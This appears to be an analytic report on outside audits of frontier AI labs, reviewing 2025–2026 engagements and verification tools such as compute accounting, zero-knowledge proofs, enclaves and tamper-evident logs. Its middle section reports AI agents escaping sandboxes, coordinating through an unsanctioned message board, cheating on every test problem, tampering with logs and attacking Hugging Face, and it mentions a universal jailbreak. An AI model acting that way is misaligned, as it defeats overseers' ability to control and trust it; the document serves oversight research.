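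A narrow scope can also limit what an audit requirement achieves. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools. According to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior meaningfully. Employers who pay for such an audit get a certificate, but the audit may do very little for job applicants.

A more serious objection is that criteria become vaguer as an audit's scope widens, which makes it harder to say what would count as failing. In its first safety framework, OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative and will keep being refined". Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, a commitment it would meet even if it consulted no one. *Independent evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, reports one commenter's view that, to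 the extent that auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions.

Homewood and colleagues answer that companies should write more specific promises, stating for example which test result would oblige them to consult an expert. Where a promise is too vague to check, the reviewer can say so. This seems right, and a public list of uncheckable promises would embarrass a company into improving them. But auditors who insist on yes-or-no questions may just tick boxes. A *maturity scale* avoids this by grading how well a process works. On Homewood and colleagues' example scale for predicting when models will reach dangerous capabilities, a company at level 1 makes few or no forecasts, and one at level 3 makes them consistently and uses them in its decisions. Such a scale takes the company more work to prepare, and two auditors are more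 likely to disagree about a grade than about a yes or no.

Safety culture is even harder to measure. The obvious method is to ask staff, but Homewood and colleagues list many reasons staff might not answer honestly. They may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. They may also hope to profit from a launch, and one study found that people may act dishonestly together when they share the reward.

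OpenAI recently dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who have heard the story may be more guarded in an interview. California's attorney general, whose state is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company's culture puts growth before safety. ITPro's description of the work that four outside evaluators will do at OpenAI covers its models, alignment tests and monitoring, but not its culture.

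Anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers would help. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance, but these are riskier because staff who would lose a bonus if an auditor found a skipped check have a new reason to hide it.

Even if staff answer honestly, an auditor would struggle to justify scoring a company's safety culture at 7 out of 10. Staff answers are more useful for deciding where to look. Suppose a company made 1,000 release decisions and skipped the required review in ten of them, all among its 30 decisions about internal tools. A random sample of 60 decisions would miss all ten about 54% of the time. If two engineers mention privately that nobody takes reviews of internal tools seriously, the auditor can read those 30 records and find all ten skipped reviews.

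## What outside assessments had reached by late 2026

Outside assessors have rarely been able to hear what a company's engineers say in private. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most assessors had the same access as any customer. Published reports often omitted the assessment methods, and some companies didn't name the assessors they had used. Most assessments measured what models could do or how they tended to behave.

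The industry described third-party assessment in much the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines it as evaluating frontier models to confirm, or add evidence for, claims about critical abilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's account has the same focus.

During 2026, a few assessors gained much deeper access to a few companies. METR did most of this work. Two others, Apollo Research and the non-profit lab Transluce, signed agreements with OpenAI in November. Only the first placement in the table comes from Brundage and colleagues. The others are inferences from their descriptions of the levels, and a reasonable reader might assign several of them to different levels.

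| Engagement | Access | Duration | Scope | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report (October 2025) | Redacted and unredacted drafts; other internal material | One-off | One kind of risk | AAL-1, according to Brundage and colleagues |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | The model and an early version of its safeguards | One-off | Cyber abilities and safeguards of one model | Part of AAL-1 (inferred) |
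| METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Internal models with chain of thought; non-public evidence | February to March | Harm by AI agents inside four companies | AAL-1, with wider scope (inferred) |
| Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) | On-site study of the agents' behavior | Six days | One incident | Fits no level (inferred) |
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | API | 10 business days | One model's effect on AI research | AAL-1 at most (inferred) |
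| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic (November 2026) | Internal data; about 15 interviews | 11 weeks | A few questions about one company | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 (inferred) |
| METR's team inside Anthropic (from October 2026) | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Under way | Risks, incidents and practices | Could reach AAL-2 (inferred) |
| Apollo Research's team inside OpenAI (announced November 2026) | Selected models, training data and staff | Four months | Whether models undermine oversight | AAL-2 for one risk at most (inferred) |
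| Transluce's team inside OpenAI (from December 2026) | A handful of models; some internal tests | Six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests | AAL-1 (inferred) |

### Early reviews and pre-release tests

In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that help cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. METR agreed with that conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, so the reviewers could see what the public would not.

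Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count this review "among the first AAL-1 audits". AAL-1 seems about right. METR could judge from confidential evidence whether the argument was coherent, but a reviewer who starts from a company's own report depends heavily on the company for the facts. They also write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist, which adds to the doubt about whether AAL-1 engagements are audits.

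The paper also mentions an outside review of the safety work behind OpenAI's gpt-oss, but doesn't give it an assurance level. METR's *Featured Research* lists METR's part in that work. A review before release is unusually valuable for gpt-oss because anyone can download its weights, so OpenAI can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a serious flaw.

Governments also test some models before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, a few collaborations with such institutes have included access to chains of thought and internal documents, which most private assessors don't get.

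One of these tests shows how quickly a result can go out of date. After six hours of expert attacks, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around its safeguards that works for many different requests. OpenAI says it then fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration. The government's finding was therefore about safeguards that customers never got, and the evidence about the released safeguards came from OpenAI. An AAL-2 auditor would have to check the final version.

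Short tests of single models continued alongside the deeper work. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and ran five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Ten business days is half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for their lowest access level. METR did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies or whether the model was well aligned. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic did not pay for the work.

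### Reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a new sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. It then reviewed a revised report from Anthropic and promised a further review if the published version contained changes that affected METR's opinion. This is a modest form of the conditions that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach to their certificates, although this one covers changes to a document, not to the AI system.

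Two months later, METR published a much less favorable review. Anthropic's February risk report included a section on the danger that its models might automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse, and the framing poor. METR's own research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys.

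METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. METR still found the case inadequate with those changes, and it published that finding even though Anthropic had a chance to fix the problems first.

METR's review did not show that the models were dangerous, since a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is weak. The review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

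METR had more evidence when it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's next risk report, from August, because Anthropic shared a private version and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A customer may care mainly about the first conclusion, but the second matters more to a compliance reviewer because a company's safety policy usually ties its duties to such thresholds.

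### Internal models at four companies

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Testing several companies can show whether they share a problem, which a review of one company's report can't. METR examined the risk that AI agents would intentionally cause harm inside the company that built them, and organized its findings by means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get the chance). The companies gave METR access to chains of thought and to non-public evidence about how they control their agents.

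METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose. No company had editorial control over the public report. A company could therefore keep an embarrassing log secret but couldn't make METR describe it as reassuring. Readers would still find it hard to tell whether a company with little published evidence against it was safe or had withheld the evidence.

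METR's work across four companies went further than AAL-1 requires in one respect, since it covered models that outsiders couldn't use and the controls around them. But it doesn't amount to four AAL-2 audits, because it concerned one kind of risk and METR had to divide its time among the companies.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in *sandboxes*, isolated environments meant to keep a model off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

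OpenAI let three outsiders conduct an investigation at its offices over a total of six days, and they describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems.

They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board to work together. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every problem in the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) pointed out that about 700 agents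 had attacked Hugging Face directly, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two.

An auditor who tested only OpenAI's released products would have had little chance of foreseeing this attack. The model that mainly drove it was for internal research only. The agents were also running with reduced safeguards, so evidence that the safeguards on released products worked would have been irrelevant. The escape depended on flaws in OpenAI's research infrastructure, which customers don't use. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, according to The Decoder, so a test of that model might have given some warning. But an auditor who tests one copy of a model through an API won't see how 1,200 copies behave once they find a place to exchange notes.

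Testing many agents together is also hard. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable as testing moves from a model to a system to several agents (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). "It's a mess," she said. For this kind of danger, inspecting the sandboxes may be more useful than testing the model again. An AAL-2 auditor might have inspected them if it had included internal testing in its sample. Even an AAL-3 auditor would have needed to notice the message board within days.

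AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors, but in this case the company's models tried to tamper with the logs. If such an attempt succeeded, an honest company could hand over false logs without knowing it.

### What six days allowed

OpenAI at first gave the three investigators only two days on site and later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Even if all three were there for all six days, they had 18 working days between them. At eight hours a day, that left about seven seconds for each of the more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, if the investigators did nothing else.

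The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The broad findings are probably reliable, because counting the agents under investigation and establishing that the board existed don't require subtle judgment. Claims about why those agents acted as they did are less certain.

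OpenAI also defined the period of the incident as 7 to 13 July. According to the version on Redwood's website, Wijk and colleagues had a slightly longer window, from 26 June to 13 July. In either case, the investigators could say little about whether agents had behaved this way in the spring. OpenAI was fairly permissive about what could be published. Except where the report notes otherwise, it removed nothing important to the conclusions.

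METR has since called for access that would allow a fuller investigation. An investigator could use an AI classifier to search the training data for similar behavior and find out how often it had occurred during training. They could also remove parts of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behavior disappears. This could identify a cause, but it needs far more computing power and time than a six-day visit allows.

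The investigation doesn't fit the AAL scale well. It went deeper than many AAL-1 audits, since the outside investigators worked on site and studied unreleased models, but it was shorter than an audit at any level and covered only one event. Strictly, it doesn't qualify for any level, though the public probably learned more about OpenAI from it than they would have from a routine AAL-1 audit.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

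In its longest completed engagement of 2026, METR examined the speed of AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR called its access to data on the company's research "unprecedented", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free access to its models.

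METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

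METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) settled on an acceleration factor of two, which means that Anthropic now makes two years of its former progress in one. A factor of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing had changed, and 2.9 would mean nearly three years of progress in one, so METR's reasons for choosing two matter a good deal. Readers can't fully learn those reasons because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

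Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defense at length. His argument is plausible, but a company could make it about almost any evidence on this subject.

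These redactions don't lower METR's own confidence, because METR saw the evidence. A heavily redacted audit could therefore, in principle, get the same assurance level as one that anybody can check. METR had the right to state that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It did not have that right in its early work on GPT-4 and Claude.

### The pledges of September 2026

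On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to bring in embedded evaluators as a first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators there would also have "employee-like access". The two companies have since carried out their promises quite differently.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, to carry out an evaluation led by its AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for the evaluation. Then, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture,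 according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to them without revealing the removed material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague. METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

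Anthropic gives embedded evaluators one of three tiers of access. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute in public. METR is in the highest tier and can read almost everything. The term "embedded evaluator" therefore doesn't indicate how much an evaluator can see or whether it needs approval to publish.

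OpenAI announced its assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms vary.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI is providing training data and records of flagged behavior for the first stage.

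Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. It will have raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce may request more access and will report what OpenAI refuses.

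METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depended on further agreement.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so this part of the program looks more like technical help than an audit.

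### How far the access goes

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and she believed that only two of the four could talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

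An engineer who knows that her whole team ignores a safety rule is unlikely to say so if the conversation must begin with a notice to her employer. Even if she does, Apollo can't publish what she said on her word alone. According to the condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo must either establish the fact independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that it declined. This rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it can also replace an employee's candid account with a written representation from the company.

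The restriction on what Transluce can publish may be more serious. It can study internal-only models but can't publish results about them. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, so if Transluce found a similar model behaving badly, it could not say so in its public report. The full version will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it, but customers and insurers would not learn of the finding.

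None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as thezvi observes. He welcomes the program and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he considers the program a retreat from Altman's promise. That seems fair, because the assessors need a list of approved staff before they can ask questions, and most employees don't.

### Whether anyone has completed an AAL-2 audit

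Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by early to mid-2026. None of the completed assessments described here clearly reached that level, but nobody certifies the levels, and a company could have commissioned a confidential AAL-2 audit for an investor or an insurer.

METR's 11-week assessment at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. It was long enough, and METR had interviews, internal data and an unredacted risk report. But METR set out to measure the pace of research, not to test safeguards or check whether staff had followed the release procedures. An AAL-2 auditor would also have examined the company's broader practices. The assessment took two and a half people 11 weeks, or only about half a person-year. At the $460,000 per person per year implied by AVERI's budget, that would cost about $240,000, less than the low end of the estimate for AAL-1.

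METR's separate engagements with Anthropic could also count together, since Brundage and colleagues accept that several audits may each cover one area. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed two sabotage reports and sections of two risk reports, tested the company's system for monitoring its agents by attacking it, and studied the speed of its research. This is a lot of outside scrutiny by industry standards, but nobody combined the results into a conclusion about the company, and METR did not examine large areas such as protecting the model weights from theft.

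The embedded teams have a better chance of reaching AAL-2. Six people from Apollo working for four months is two person-years, or about $920,000 at the same rate, which is close to the $1 million estimate for AAL-2. Apollo's access to training data also partly resembles AAL-3. But its findings will cover only one risk, and it would finish no earlier than March 2027, even if it began on the day of the announcement. Transluce's six weeks are too short for AAL-2.

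METR's team at Anthropic is the strongest candidate for AAL-2, because its terms cover the company's practices as well as its models. At the start of December, the team's presence there had been public for less than seven weeks. To reach AAL-2, the team would have to stay for months, repeat some of Anthropic's tests, read the records behind particular releases and state a conclusion about them. AAL-3 would be much harder to reach, partly because Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture from METR, which also works with Anthropic's competitors.

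## The technical obstacles to the two highest levels

METR's team inside Anthropic can read nearly everything the company's own risk staff can. If the team finds no sign of a secret model, the company may not have one, or someone may have kept it out of the files. AAL-2 auditors can accept that doubt because they assume the company is not deceiving them, but auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 have to remove most of it.

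### The completeness problem

An auditor at the upper levels must check that the company's evidence is accurate and that the company hasn't left out anything that would change the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues call the second task, which is much harder, the *completeness problem*. One email can prove that a secret project existed, but an auditor who has read 10,000 harmless emails still can't rule one out, because the company may have deleted the emails that mention it.

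Some of the most dangerous acts leave almost no trace. An engineer can disable a filter with a one-line change and restore it an hour later, or someone can carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick. In either case, every document the auditor asked for may still be accurate.

These acts may be mistakes or deliberate deception, by either people or AI systems. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI systems would probably be unable to scheme against an audit in very sophisticated ways for at least a few months, but that auditors would eventually have to plan for it.

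Nobody can search for every secret, so one proposal is to limit how much a company could hide. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing power, which is much harder to hide than an email.

### Compute accounting

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method of compute accounting. A data center's operator declares what its chips did, and the auditor checks the declarations by rerunning some of the work and classifying the rest. The auditor then subtracts the verified work from the total the chips could have done, and the remainder is the most computing a hidden project could have used.

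Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they achieve 40% of that on average. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so in that time the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

If the auditor can account for 98% of the roughly 10²⁶ operations available on those chips in that month, about 2 × 10²⁴ remain unaccounted for. That is too few for a hidden training run of 10²⁵ operations, which rules out a secret model to rival the company's flagship. It is still enough to train a sizeable model in secret. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so 2 × 10²⁴ operations could train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5 trillion tokens.

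The bound is almost useless for ruling out fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of hacking data takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one of the company's 100,000 chips could do in less than two days. To rule this out by accounting alone, the auditor would have to explain all but 0.00006% of the month's work. Disabling a filter or copying the weights takes practically no computing power, so compute accounting can't detect either.

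A company could also use the spare 2% every month, which would add up to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations over a year. The auditor therefore needs to state a limit for the whole period, not just for each month.

Even 98% may be hard to reach, because the auditor has to know how much of their capacity the chips used. If the average was really 45% and not 40%, the chips performed an extra 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the supposed remainder. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an honest company might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest company could use the same explanation to hide a run half the size of the declared one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* nonetheless rated compute accounting as moderately feasible and less than a year away.

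The budget also covers only the chips that the auditor knows about, and a company could rent others under a different name. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers tracking electricity or algorithms instead, but concludes that outsiders can track computing power less intrusively. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a receipt for every workload. The owner of a large weather-simulation cluster could then use a full month of receipts to prove that none of its chips had been used for AI.

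### Six tools

Compute accounting needs evidence that the declared work took place, and AAL-4 needs evidence about much smaller acts. Brundage and colleagues point to several technologies that might provide such evidence.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What the auditor must trust | Largest public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A private model and a claim about it | A short proof of the claim | The mathematics, and that the claim is the right one | Models with 13 billion parameters |
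| Proof of training | Training data, code and saved copies of the model | Evidence that this training run produced this model | The mathematics, or whoever reruns the training | Every step, for a small image model |
| Hardware attestation | The software loaded on a chip | A signed fingerprint of that software | The chip's maker, and that nobody has opened the chip | A live Google service |
| Secure enclave | One party's model and another's test questions | Test results | The chip's maker, the host and the approved code | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
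| Tamper-evident log | Events inside the company | A record that nobody can alter unnoticed | That the system recorded the events correctly at first | None known in a frontier AI audit |
| One-way data link | A few agreed measurements | A small stream of signals | The sensors, and that the link has no return path | None known in a frontier AI audit |

### Zero-knowledge proofs and proofs of training

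A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company convince an auditor that a statement about private data is true without revealing anything more about the data. The company first gives the auditor a *commitment* to its model, a digital fingerprint that would not match if even one weight changed. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the stated result. The auditor doesn't need to trust the company or the maker of its chips.

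According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), checking such a proof takes little computation, and producing it is the bottleneck. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports results for zkLLM, an existing system, on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving one *inference*, meaning one run of the model on an input, took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. Sun and colleagues, who developed zkLLM, reported in 2024 that a complete proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took less than 15 minutes.

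At 388 seconds per proof, a company that answered a million requests a day would need about 4,500 machines to prove every answer, even for a model far smaller than today's best. Four or five machines would be enough if the company committed to all its answers and the auditor then picked one in a thousand at random to be proved. A company that used an unapproved model for 1% of requests would still almost certainly fail the check.

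Researchers are also making the proofs faster to produce. The lighter method in the same paper takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the numbers the model computes. The company then reveals only the numbers along a path through the network, and checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. The proof is much larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and an auditor who sees only part of a calculation gets less certainty than from a proof of all of it. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once and the proof takes only as long as the slowest layer. It reports proof sizes only for layers up to 768 numbers wide, less than a fifth of the width of Llama-2-7B.

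*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to test results. The auditor fixes how to score the test and what score is acceptable, and the company commits to its weights. The auditor chooses the test questions only after this, so the company can't adjust the model to suit them. The company then runs the committed model on the questions and proves that it got the score it claims. For a model with 13 billion parameters, producing the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations in the network, on a text of 512 tokens, so a full test would take longer.

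The method reveals the auditor's questions to the company, which could train its next model on them. The proof doesn't show how the company trained the model or whether its customers get the same model.

A *proof of training* is meant to show how a model was produced, so that an auditor could confidently count the training run in the compute budget. Proving every step is extremely slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. They also cite privacy-preserving training whose proof took around 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They call the same approach impractical for large language models with current techniques, so they prove the test result instead of the training.

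The alternative is to rerun parts of the training and compare the results. Repeating 5% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 5,000 of the chips in the earlier example for a month. No auditor owns that many, and an auditor who borrows them from the company has to trust the company's machines. The rerun may also differ slightly from the original even if the company was honest, because chips can produce different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. The auditor therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest company could try to keep its discrepancies small enough to be accepted.

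### Hardware attestation

A chip that supports attestation uses secret keys, put there by the manufacturer, to sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains why the fingerprint alone isn't enough. If the approved software lets an administrator log in from outside, the administrator can change the program after the chip has signed. So the auditor also has to inspect the software to confirm that nobody can change the program this way.

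If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the software and check that the fingerprint matches. One honest person can then expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. But the lowest layers of software on the chip are secret, so the auditor has to rely on the manufacturer for those.

Google already uses attestation in a large commercial product, Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on users' requests in the cloud. Google says that nobody else can read the requests, "not even Google". The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025) reports that the machines connect only to programs that have been verified as approved. An AI company could use the same check to prove to an auditor that only audited models were running.

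The product's outside review also shows how much a clean report can leave out. Ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on the system. They did not examine the AMD-based platform that provides the protected environment, which was out of scope. t3n's *Mehr Privatsphäre für Gemini-Nutzer* reports that they found three problems in the attestation mechanism that could have let attackers disrupt the service. They also found that, under certain conditions, users might be identifiable from the timing of their requests. Google rated that risk as low.

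Google itself designs some of the chips in this system, so for those chips an auditor can't make the usual assumption that cheating would require the company to conspire with a separate chipmaker.

### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the owner of the computer can't read it. An AI company and an auditor that don't trust each other can put the company's model and the auditor's test questions into one enclave, run the test and take out only the results. This hides the model's weights from the auditor and the questions from the company, so the auditor can reuse the questions.

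OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used public material instead of real secrets. GPT-2, an old model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. The participants needed 28 minutes to agree on the test and run it, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the model took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

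In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described a second pilot, this one using real secrets. Outsiders tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google their questions. AVERI, the institute behind the AALs, used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that writes benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

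Each side also had to approve the other's code without necessarily reading all of it, since the code could contain trade secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a solution that lets a party black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. A function on the list can add two rows of numbers, for example, but can't send anything out of the enclave. The other party then knows that the hidden code can't leak its data, even without knowing what the code does.

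The second pilot is the clearest technical progress towards the upper levels since January, when the paper on AALs could cite only the GPT-2 test. Everyone who wrote it up works for an organization that took part, so a test by somebody who wanted it to fail would be useful. The model was also small and cheap, and probably no longer met the one-year definition of frontier AI.

Larger models will be harder to protect. Trask and colleagues, citing work from 2023, put the slowdown from enclaves at less than 5%, but the pilot used machines with a single H100, a chip with about 80 gigabytes of memory. *AViD Workshop 2026*, which summarizes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that the most powerful models take up several terabytes and that current enclaves are generally not suitable for running them at scale. Two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 H100s. The 2024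 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal secrets about a model.

Enclaves don't solve the completeness problem either, because the company decides which weights to load. It could load a model with no hidden abilities and leave the dangerous one on another server.

### Logs and one-way links

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody alters the record of a March filter change, the fingerprints of all later entries stop matching. The auditor only needs to get a copy of the latest fingerprint from time to time, because the company then can't rewrite earlier entries without detection. Fingerprinting takes very little computation. *NanoZK* uses a chain of this kind inside a model, and each fingerprint takes about a fifth of a millisecond.

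A log can be intact but still incomplete if an engineer can disable a filter without creating an entry. A flaw in the logging software would have the same effect, so AAL-4 calls for *formally verified* tools, meaning software mathematically proven to do what its designers specified.

Such proofs used to take years, but AI may be making them much less work. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how engineers and AI agents proved the correctness of the encryption code in Signal, a messaging app. They wrote more than six million lines of proof, and the agents asked people to review about one percent of the codebase. An earlier proof of a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, took six years. The new method might easily work for a logging tool. The proof would cover how the tool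 handles an event, but not whether anyone reported the event to it.

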